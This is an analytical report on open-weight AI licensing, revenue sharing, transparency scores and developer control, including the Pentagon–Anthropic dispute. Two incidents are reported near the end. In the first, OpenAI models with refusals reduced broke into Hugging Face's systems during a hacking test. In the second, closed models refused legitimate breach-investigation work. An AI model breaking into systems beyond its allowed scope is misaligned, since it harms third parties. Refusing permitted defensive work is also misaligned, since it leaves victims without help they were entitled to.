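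OpenAI and Anthropic are in an awkward position here because they trained their own models on other people's writing without permission and defended this as fair use. They could reply that their customers, unlike those writers, agreed to the terms.

### How licences turn free weights into income

A plain MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish and sell a model, provided they keep the copyright notice. The developer earns nothing from the licence itself. In July 2025, Moonshot based Kimi K2's licence on this text (reproduced in AboutCode's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*). Its one added condition was that a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently (quoted by Willison, 2026, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which gave Moonshot publicity but no fee.

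Kimi K3's licence, printed on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, keeps that condition with the new name and adds another for any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business or has an affiliate that does. Such a business gives others access to run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If the company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially.

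The limit counts all revenue, not only revenue from K3. A host that earns $8 million and belongs to a group earning another $15 million needs an agreement, while an independent host of the same size does not. A hospital chain with billions in revenue can run K3 for its own staff without an agreement. A travel agency can also put K3 inside a customer chatbot without one, because it sells travel and doesn't give customers general access to the model. A gateway that only passes requests to other hosts is also outside the definition.

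The condition covers "any commercial purpose", so a large cloud company that sells access to other models would need an agreement even to build K3 into its own office software. It would still need one if it fine-tuned K3 first, because the condition also covers modified versions.

Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open are similar but more restrictive. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that companies need a separate agreement if they sell the model as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert gives the limit as $20 million a month and applies it to companies deploying the model in general. Riley's version is probably right, because it is more detailed and fits his report that developers can put the model in their own software for free.

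| | Plain MIT | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but the terms also cover the result |
| Selling hosted access | Free | Free | Agreement above $20 million in 12 months, including affiliates | Agreement above $20 million in 12 months |
| Displaying the model's name | Not required | Only for very large products | Only for very large products | Required for products built on it |
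| Extra limits on use | None | None | None | No military or critical-infrastructure use, plus a usage policy |
| Terms covering the model's output | None | None | None | Yes |

The last row could matter to anyone who wants to train another model. Lambert says Meta's terms leave it unclear whether people can safely use Muse Spark Open to make training data. He also says almost nobody followed the naming rules for Llama and Kimi, so some of these conditions may have little effect.

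Moonshot sells access to its models and Meta makes most of its money from advertising, yet they chose almost the same revenue limit. Meta also released the much smaller Muse Glimmer under a plain Apache 2.0 licence, a choice Willison (2026) welcomed in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*. A company's main source of income therefore doesn't predict its licence very well. The size of the model may be a better guide. People can run Glimmer on their own devices, but K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so most customers need a host, and Moonshot can charge that host. A developer that sets terms like these also loses the EU's open-source exemption.

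### How much would Moonshot receive?

Moonshot has demanded a 30% share of Kimi K3 revenue from the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google (*Moonshot Negotiates Revenue Share with Microsoft, Amazon, and Google*), according to three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. By late August, the four companies had not reached an agreement or settled how to divide the revenue, what data Moonshot could see or how to audit token counts, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*.

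Moonshot has reportedly signed similar deals with smaller cloud providers. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that one Chinese company, Chinasoft International, confirmed its agreement in July.

On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A customer who sent a million tokens and received 200,000 would pay $6, of which Moonshot would get $1.80 at the full 30%.

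Wing estimates that companies hosting open models keep 40 to 45 cents of each dollar after running costs. Paying Moonshot 30 cents would leave 10 to 15 cents for everything else, including filters and account checks. K3 sells for much more than most open models, so its hosts may have better margins. Even so, the fee leaves them less to spend on safety, while helping to pay for Moonshot's next model.

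Data access could be an even harder question. Moonshot needs reliable token counts to calculate its share, but it doesn't need to read customers' prompts. According to The Next Web, business customers will likely want a clear answer about data access before they send anything sensitive.

### Would a contract expose Moonshot to sanctions?

The blog Interconnected argued on the day of the release that the new licence gives the US government more power over K3. Previously, an American host could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit this, because they might treat a download as "information", which the main American sanctions law exempts.

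A contract with payments is much harder to describe that way. The Commerce Department can block some technology transactions involving companies from "foreign adversary" countries, including China. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list that bars Americans from doing business with it. The Next Web reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested blacklisting the company.

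The argument holds for a full sanctions list, which would bar American hosts from paying Moonshot. Large hosts could not then make the agreement the licence requires, so they would have to stop selling K3 or break the licence. A company running K3 for its own staff needs no agreement, so its position would hardly change. Because of the revenue condition, sanctions on Moonshot would effectively ban large American hosts from selling K3, even if the courts protected downloads.

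It is weaker for other measures. The Entity List's export restrictions would not necessarily stop an American host from paying Moonshot for a licence. The Commerce Department's rules on technology transactions define a transaction broadly enough to include simply using a product, so they might cover a free download too. A contract would make the government's case easier in court but might not be necessary.

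The threat of sanctions alone could also hurt Moonshot. A cautious American cloud company may refuse to sign while the threat remains, and Moonshot would then lose the fee and the customers it hoped to reach through that cloud.

### The openness trap

Developers also affect adaptation through how much they publish. Good documentation, code and tools make a model easier to adapt, but they may also help customers to move to a rival. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, worked out when a developer would hold some of this back. They imagine a developer, a business that adapts its model for users, and a rival with an equally capable model:

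1. The developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to make its model.
2. The business decides how much work to put into adapting the model. More work gives a better product, which people use more.
3. The rival arrives and charges the low fee.
4. The business stays or switches, then adapts the model it has chosen.

Let x be the openness of the first model, on a scale from 0 to 1.5, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be the quality of the product in the two periods. The value of k measures how much experience with the first model helps the business to adapt it again. In one of their numerical examples, the costs of adaptation are:

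First period = Q₁² / (1 + x)

Second period, same model = Q₂² / (2.5 × (1 + k·Q₁))

Second period, rival's model = Q₂² / (2.5 × (1 + x))

Openness reduces the cost of switching because the business can reuse some of the published tools with the rival's model. Experience reduces only the cost of staying. If both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the business stays when k·Q₁ is at least x.

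In this example the business earns 5 for each unit of use before it pays the fee, which is 2.5 or 0.5. The most profitable choice for the developer then depends on k:

| k | Strategy | First fee | Openness | Q₁ | Q₂ | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 14.06 | Rival's |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.50 | Original |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 13.55 | Original |

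When experience matters little, the developer can't easily keep the business as a customer, so it opens the model fully and charges a high fee while it can. When experience matters more, it restricts openness to make switching harder. When experience matters a great deal, a low fee works better because it encourages heavy early use, which ties the business to the model even though the model is quite open.

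At k = 0.20, a government rule requiring full openness helps, because the fee stays the same and quality rises in both periods. At k = 0.26, the rule raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.50, but that is enough for the business to switch later. The developer no longer gains from a low first fee, so it raises that fee from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period quality falls from 5.42 to 3.13, while second-period quality rises only from 13.55 to 14.06. The combined benefit to users and all three companies falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

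Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. In another example, the government pays the business 0.5 for each unit of use. If experience is just strong enough for the developer to prefer the low fee of 0.8, the subsidy can lead it to charge 2.5 and restrict openness. The business then pays 2.0 after the subsidy, more than the 0.8 it would pay without one.

The trap can disappear if the business can use its experience with the rival's model, because the developer then finds it harder to keep the business by charging a low fee. It can also disappear if the published material does little to help customers switch. Even if neither condition holds, the trap in the first example occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the top of the range that Xu and colleagues consider. They leave out safety, which a government would have to weigh separately.

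Real businesses can keep some of their experience when they switch models. The travel agency could reuse its documents, training examples and test questions, though it would probably have to rewrite its instructions. It would lose the tuned weights if they were on a closed service. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Lock-in was evidently weak for many of these customers, but they may not be typical, because a gateway attracts people who want to switch easily.

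### Do people use the freedom to adapt?

In the 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. Users of open models applied them to an average of 5.1 kinds of work, compared with 4.6 for closed models, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often.

Mozilla also asked about the obstacles to using open models. These are some of the answers from its weighted sample of 1,411:

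| Obstacle | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Poor performance | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

Few people complained about performance, which supports Mozilla's view that the main problem is tools. But the most common complaint was cost, and better software can only partly reduce the price of chips. Mozilla responds that people who had given up on open models mentioned cost no more often than people who still used them. They more often mentioned operational problems such as deployment.

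Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it benefits from an explanation that makes the problem look fixable. It had less reason to exaggerate the 12-point gap, which reflects badly on the models it promotes.

Many of the open-model users counted in the survey may never alter the weights. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Some of these are only compressed copies that run on smaller machines, but the count excludes versions that companies keep private.

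Many businesses seem to care more about price than about being able to alter a model. Dhruv Amin, whose company makes a tool for building apps, told Gillin that using the most powerful models for every task was like "chartering a jet to cross the street". A business can save that money by sending requests to a host, without training a model itself. It may still benefit from other people's freedom to adapt models, for example by choosing a version that someone else has tuned for customer service.

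Much of this work depends on Hugging Face, which Nvidia bought in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion, according to Gillin. The purchase gives a chip company control of the main library of open models, though anyone can still host copies elsewhere if a model's licence allows it.

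## Does the source of a company's revenue predict its transparency?

A business that adapts someone else's model needs to know what went into it and how the developer tested it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the fullest comparison of what companies disclose about these aspects of their foundation models, the large models that other products are built on. The third edition, published in December 2025, was still the latest in early December 2026, and its scores cover the companies' main models as of mid-2025.

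### How the Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its tested abilities and risks; and 36 concern its use after release. For example, a company can earn a point by disclosing how much energy training used or how it enforces its usage policy.

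The researchers asked 23 companies to write a report answering all 100 questions, and seven did. The researchers wrote reports for six others they considered too important to leave out, using public documents and help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then correct mistakes or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

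| Company | Score | Main model | Customers | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Closed | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Open | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Closed | Both | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | Closed | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Closed | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Closed | Both | Company |
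| DeepSeek | 32 | Open | Both | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Open | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Open | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Closed | Both | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | Closed | Consumers | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | Closed | Both | Researchers |

These scores measure what the public can find out about a company, not how well it behaves. *Silent Updates* (2026), a separate scorecard of developers' disclosures, warns that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. A company with a high score can still behave badly, for example by publishing a clear usage policy and enforcing it poorly.

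Companies' average score was 58 in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) and 41 in the 2025 edition. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because only nine indicators stayed the same and some of the others became stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point with any clear description of several abilities, even an incomplete one, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

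The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49, about a third of the headline drop, and some of that decline probably comes from the stricter questions.

### Open or closed, business or consumer

The five companies with open-weight models averaged 50, and the eight with closed models averaged 35. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, probably the three best-known open developers at the time, averaged only 30. IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, greatly raised the average for open models.

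Dividing the companies by customer gives a larger gap. The four that sell only to businesses averaged 68, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged 22.5. The gap was widest on the 34 indicators covering data, labour and computing. The business sellers earned about five times as many points on these as the others, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Given the overall average for those indicators, that is roughly 21 points against four.

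To separate the two factors, the table below sorts the companies by both at once and gives the average score of each group.

| | Sells only to businesses | Serves consumers, or both |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 80.5 (IBM, AI21 Labs) | 29.7 (DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba) |
| Closed | 55.5 (Writer, Amazon) | 28.0 (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Midjourney, xAI) |

Customer type makes a difference of 51 points among the open developers and 27.5 among the closed ones. Open release makes a difference of 25 points among companies that sell to businesses, but less than two among the rest. A larger share of the open developers sell to businesses. If both groups had the same mix of customers as the 13 companies together, the gap between them would shrink from 15 points to nine.

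Much of the open developers' remaining lead depends on IBM. Without IBM, they lead the closed developers by only four points, while the companies that sell to businesses still lead the other companies by 30.

Customer type is only a rough guide to where a company's money comes from. Wan and colleagues counted a company as serving both consumers and businesses if it had an Android app and sold access to its main model through its own API. A company with only the app counted as a consumer company, and one with only the API as a business seller. Anthropic therefore counts as serving both, although most of its income comes from businesses and developers. Moving it to the business group changes the averages only slightly, to 64 and 26. Meta counts as a consumer company, although nearly all its money comes from advertisers.

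### What 13 companies can show

Groups this small could differ by chance. The gap between open and closed developers could easily be a coincidence, because 199 of the 1,287 ways to pick five of the 13 companies, or about 15%, give an average of at least 50. The gap by customer type is harder to dismiss, because only three of the 715 ways to pick four companies, or about 0.4%, give an average of 68 or more.

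The gap could still be due to chance, though. Wan and colleagues also divided the companies by region, membership of an industry group and other traits, and anyone who tries enough divisions will find a large gap somewhere. The groups are also tiny, and scores can differ widely within one. Writer and Amazon both sell closed models to businesses, yet their scores are 33 points apart.

Even a gap that isn't luck may have another cause.

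#### Effort

All four companies that sell to businesses wrote their own reports, so they could disclose information they had never published. On 59% of the indicators about data, labour and computing, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points. Part of the fivefold gap therefore reflects who wrote each report.

Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own reports, and they averaged 36. The business sellers lead these three companies by 32 points, compared with 39 over all nine. Effort therefore seems to explain some of the gap but not most of it. Having business customers may itself make a company more likely to put in that effort, because a company that regularly answers buyers' questionnaires already has staff and documents for the job. If so, comparing only the companies that made an effort understates the effect of having business customers.

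Another problem is that Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere, which all sell a great deal to businesses, declined to take part. One company told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on enterprise customers. The Index may therefore have included the companies selling to businesses that were most willing to be transparent.

#### Size and cost

Company size explains very little. The six established firms averaged 41, and the seven start-ups averaged 40. The established firms are Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and xAI, which Wan and colleagues include because it is now combined with X.

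The cost of the model may matter more than who the customers are. IBM said its model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer said its own cost $7 million to $8 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions has more to lose if a rival learns its methods. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing for the models thought to have used the most. Amazon fits this explanation better than the one about customers. By the Index's definition it sells only to businesses, but it competes with the largest developers, and it earned one of the nine points for computing and none for the properties of its data.

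This is hard to test, because IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose what their models cost.

#### The earlier editions

If business customers make a company transparent, they should have done so before 2025 too. Six companies appear in all three editions, and their customers stayed broadly the same.

| Average score | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs and Amazon (businesses) | 18.5 | 58.0 | 52.5 |
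| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (consumers, or both) | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |

In 2023 the two companies that sell to businesses were far behind. They moved ahead in 2024, when companies began writing their own reports, and AI21 Labs gained 50 points. Perhaps the two had been giving the information to their customers privately and only needed an occasion to publish it, or perhaps they decided that a good score would help them sell. Either way, anyone who used customer type in 2023 to predict the order would have been wrong.

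### Reasons to disclose and reasons not to

A company that builds a model into its own product takes on the model's risks. A bank, for example, needs to know whether the training data could expose it to a lawsuit and which groups the model is biased against. Someone who wants help with a birthday speech has much less use for a list of data sources. IBM uses the slogan "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust" to advertise to business customers.

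This reasoning makes sense, but it explains why a company would inform its customers, not the public. A large buyer can ask for documents under a confidentiality agreement. Public disclosure is more useful for reaching buyers who haven't yet spoken to a salesperson, and for small customers who can't demand documents.

Most of the reasons for secrecy concern competitors and the courts. Google told the researchers that its computing power figures, together with the number of parameters and a summary of the data, could reveal its approach to rivals. It also worried that someone who knew its data sources could plant harmful material in them. Anthropic gave much less detail. For 27 of the 100 indicators, it answered that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage.

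Google's argument is reasonable for computing and architecture. It would be a weak excuse for hiding what a company pays the workers who write and label its data, which is also one of the indicators, because that information would help a rival very little.

Copyright gives companies a reason to hide their training data in particular. *Can Open Be Too Open* (2026) points out that if a developer publishes this data, anyone can search it for their own work, but proving that a text was used is much harder when the data is secret. Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the model's training data, and authors cited the paper when they sued the company in July 2023. After Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, few companies will want to publish such a list voluntarily. Some open projects now publish most of their data but not all.

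The EU and California require summaries of training data, which may raise the lowest scores in a future edition. But Orr argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that such summaries leave out the practices and reasoning behind a dataset.

The kinds of information companies disclose fit these incentives better than the differences between companies do. All 13 publish their terms of use, which help them in court, and a log of changes, which helps their customers. Twelve publish test results showing what their models can do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, and a bad result could become evidence in a lawsuit. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests, and a large overlap would inflate the results.

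IBM shows that a company can ignore most of these pressures. It earned all 34 points for model development, which covers areas such as data, labour and computing, and it was the only company to describe its data in enough detail for others to replicate it. It did so even though authors could sue it for a lot of money. But IBM gives its models away to help sell consulting and software, so it loses little if a rival copies them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by members of the same team, concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. That is true but incomplete, because disclosure puts less of IBM's revenue at risk than it would of OpenAI's.

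A Chinese hedge fund owns and finances DeepSeek, while Alibaba makes its money from online shopping and cloud computing. But their results matched on 88 of the Index's 100 indicators, and no two companies matched more closely. Both published weights and some technical detail, but very little about how people used their models.

### What outsiders can learn without being told

Once a company releases a model's weights, outsiders can count the parameters for themselves, see how the layers fit together, measure how much computing power each answer needs and test what the model refuses to do. According to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), people who run the model on their own hardware can also trace where their data goes.

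Z.AI, then called Zhipu AI, did not reply when the Index's researchers contacted it in 2025. Outsiders can still test the models it releases, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

Releasing a model's weights almost automatically satisfies three of the Index's 100 indicators, which cover the weights themselves, the model's basic properties such as its size, and its detailed architecture. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba earned all three points, while the six closed companies that serve consumers or both groups earned none. Without those indicators, the open companies average 26.7 and the closed ones 28.0, so the best-known open developers disclosed slightly less than their closed competitors beyond what people could see in the files.

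A model's weights don't show where its training data came from, what the data workers earned, how much energy the training used, which outside experts tested the model or how people use it. Anthropic, which hosts its own models, published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude.

A company can sometimes earn a point on the Index for information it doesn't have, if it explains this and names whoever does. IBM and Writer both said they lacked details from their customers about how people used their models, and they scored 80% and 100% respectively on usage data. The rule is fair to companies that really don't know, but it may also have given companies that sell to businesses a few extra points for information the public still doesn't have.

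### Why Meta and Mistral fell

Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. Both companies were competing to sell or promote much more expensive models than before, so these declines seem to support the idea that commercial pressure reduces disclosure. Comparing the nine companies in both editions provides a rough test of that idea.

| Company | Release in 2024 | Release in 2025 | Change in score |
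|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Closed | Open | +31 |
| Writer | Closed | Closed | +16 |
| Amazon | Closed | Closed | −2 |
| Anthropic | Closed | Closed | −5 |
| Google | Closed | Closed | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | Closed | Open | −9 |
| OpenAI | Closed | Closed | −14 |
| Meta | Open | Open | −29 |
| Mistral | Open | Closed | −37 |

Meta is the clearer case. It released weights and wrote its own report in both years, so the fall happened because it published less, not because it changed how it released models or put less effort into the form. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, whereas its report for Llama 2 had listed the kinds of harm it tried to prevent. It also stopped describing the stages of training, their objectives and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data. It still named the type of chip used for computing but no longer said how many it used.

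However, Meta's advertising income explains this change no better than it explains the company's changes of release policy. Stronger competition might explain it and would fit Meta's later decision to keep its best model closed, but Meta has not said that competition was the reason. Meta also did not become secretive about everything, as it was the only large American technology company to give an estimate of the emissions from training.

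Mistral is less useful as a test because three things changed between its 2024 and 2025 scores. The 2024 score was for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and the 2025 score was for Medium 3, a closed one. Mistral also stopped writing its own report, and the questions changed.

A newer audit helps to separate these causes. In *What Carries Forward*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the 2025 indicators, all about the first stage of training, to the documents published with 41 open models. Mistral 7B met just one of the 24. Yet with the same model, Mistral had earned a respectable score in the 2024 Index, including at least 15 points for data, labour, computing and methods. Most of those points probably came from answers that Mistral wrote for the Index. When it stopped answering, its score in that area fell to zero. The fall therefore reflects Mistral's reluctance to fill in a long form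 more than its decision to close a model, though that reluctance may have commercial causes too.

IBM and Writer needed to earn money as much as the other companies did, but both became more transparent. AI21 Labs also sells to businesses and switched to open weights, but it stopped disclosing how much data and energy its training had used. Commercial pressure doesn't affect every company's transparency in the same way. It seems most likely to encourage secrecy when rivals could use the information and customers aren't asking for it.

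The other open-weight models that Islam and Zaman examined also tended to become less transparent. When they compared each release with the previous one in the same family, scores fell in ten cases, rose in five and stayed the same in five. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 as its models became famous. Some of the lost points may reflect poor record-keeping, because a developer that kept the same method but didn't say so got no credit for its earlier description.

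### Developers that don't depend on sales

The Index leaves out universities and non-profits because their practices differ from those of companies, so it can't show whether grants make developers more transparent. Islam and Zaman's audit includes both groups. In it, 14 fully open models averaged 16.1 points out of 24, compared with 5.2 for 27 open-weight models. The lowest fully open score was 14 and the highest open-weight score was 10.

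Part of this gap comes from how models were classified, since a model counted as fully open only if its developer had released substantial code and data, and several indicators measure whether developers release these. But grants seem to support this kind of openness. The second and third versions of Olmo scored 17, and the first version of Apertus scored 15.

Apertus also came first in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that checks models against the documentation rules in the EU's AI Act. The larger Apertus model scored 38 out of 42, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and several small models from Google and Meta scored 31. The gap between public and commercial models is much smaller in *MÖVE*, so its size depends heavily on which questions the assessors ask.

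Grants are neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency. The highest score in Islam and Zaman's audit, 18, went to Cerebras-GPT, from a company that sells AI chips and benefits when other people learn to train models on them. The Falcon models come from a research institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi. The first group of them scored 10, tied with the first Llama for the best result of any open-weight release. By 2025 the score for the newest Falcon release had fallen to 6, two points below Llama 3.1.

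## Who can change or withdraw a model after release?

A developer's disclosures about a model describe it at the time of release. The developer of a closed model can later alter it, raise its price, suspend its users or retire it, but no developer has these powers over a downloaded copy.

Some closed models fall in between. A government department, for example, may get a copy on computers that the developer can't reach.

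| | Closed model on the developer's service | Closed model on a customer's systems | Open-weight model on another company's service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the model? | Developer | Customer, with versions the developer supplies | Host | Whoever holds the copy |
| Who can see the requests? | Developer | Customer | Host | Whoever holds the copy |
| Who can withdraw it? | Developer | Developer, by ending the contract | Host, but users can move to another | Nobody else |

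### Amodei's argument from irrevocability

In his July 2026 reply to the open letter, published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that his main worry was authoritarian governments building stronger models than the United States. He thinks that danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. But he thinks publication matters for his second worry, the use of powerful models in cyberattacks and biological attacks, because nobody can withdraw weights after their release.

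Mistakes in testing can therefore do more harm with an open model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious fault its developer missed, and the fault does one unit of harm for each month people use the model. If a closed developer withdraws the model after a month, the expected harm is 0.1 units. If people use open copies for two years, it is 2.4 units. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that much of the extra danger comes from how long people keep using a faulty model.

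The calculation assumes that attackers have no equally good alternative. If they have one, releasing the open model adds little harm, and withdrawing the closed model prevents little.

Amodei says the tests he wants for all sufficiently capable models would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to them because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one promising way to make open models safer.

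### Nvidia's reply

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* does not dispute that released weights cannot be recalled. It argues that people who defend computer systems need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines, and adds that attackers can misuse closed models too.

Nvidia's case is much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, because cybersecurity defenders can quickly fix a flaw once they find it. Its request that policymakers treat open models as "defensive assets" is therefore too broad.

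The programmer antirez makes a different objection to Amodei. He expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading developer while its staff are testing a new model. Control over released models would not prevent that kind of accident.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters to measure what they could do (OpenAI, 2026). One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

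After a break-in, Hugging Face needed to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried commercial closed models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

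To do this, Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could use without another company's permission, but it didn't need to study GLM-5.2's weights or retrain the model. A closed developer can offer something similar by relaxing its filters for users it has vetted, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, so it would have to apply in advance.

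Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the stolen passwords and other credentials that the log referred to also stayed within its systems. If a closed service had agreed to help, it would have received them.

Some supporters of open models overstate the case for them. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after detecting it, but the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), written by an employee of the open-model developer Reflection, claims that Hugging Face used the model "to deter the attack". Although its business depends on open models, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

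OpenAI's control over its models helped after the breach. The company deactivated and encrypted the prototype and stopped its researchers from using it. These steps would have achieved little if others had already downloaded the weights. But OpenAI had the same control before the breach and failed to prevent it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A customer may see a developer's control as a danger rather than a protection. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025, and in July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

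The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for anything lawful, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

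#### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under the law in her case, which defines the term as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

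Lin also examined what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. The Pentagon had warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed copy, or see the Pentagon's requests. A copy doesn't change by itself, and to update it Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

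Anthropic's two bans were therefore only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing. Claude was a closed model, but Anthropic had little more control over the Pentagon's copy than a developer has over weights that others have downloaded.

#### The appeals ruling

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude's continued use as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon feared what Anthropic might do to Claude, so the court in effect accepted that a developer's power over its model can be a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the company met the law's definition of such a risk.

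The courts were applying different laws, so they could reach different results. Anthropic can also influence a model without accessing a running copy, because it decides how to train each new version, and a customer who wants the improvements has to accept the rest of the training too. Lin answered that the Pentagon can test each version first, and that the government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would be inadequate.

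On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, when the September ruling still stood. After the California decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

#### What the dispute means for safeguards

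*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product. This is a reasonable ground for choosing a different supplier but a weaker one for calling the company a threat, especially as the Pentagon wrote on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

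CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Other developers that want government work now have a financial reason to drop usage limits like Anthropic's, even if they think those limits make their models safer.

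An open-weight model would have solved only part of the Pentagon's problem. The Pentagon could have kept using it after a dispute with the developer, but the developer would still have decided how it was trained. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are hard to understand. Open weights can also come with conditions. Meta, for example, bans military use of Muse Spark Open.

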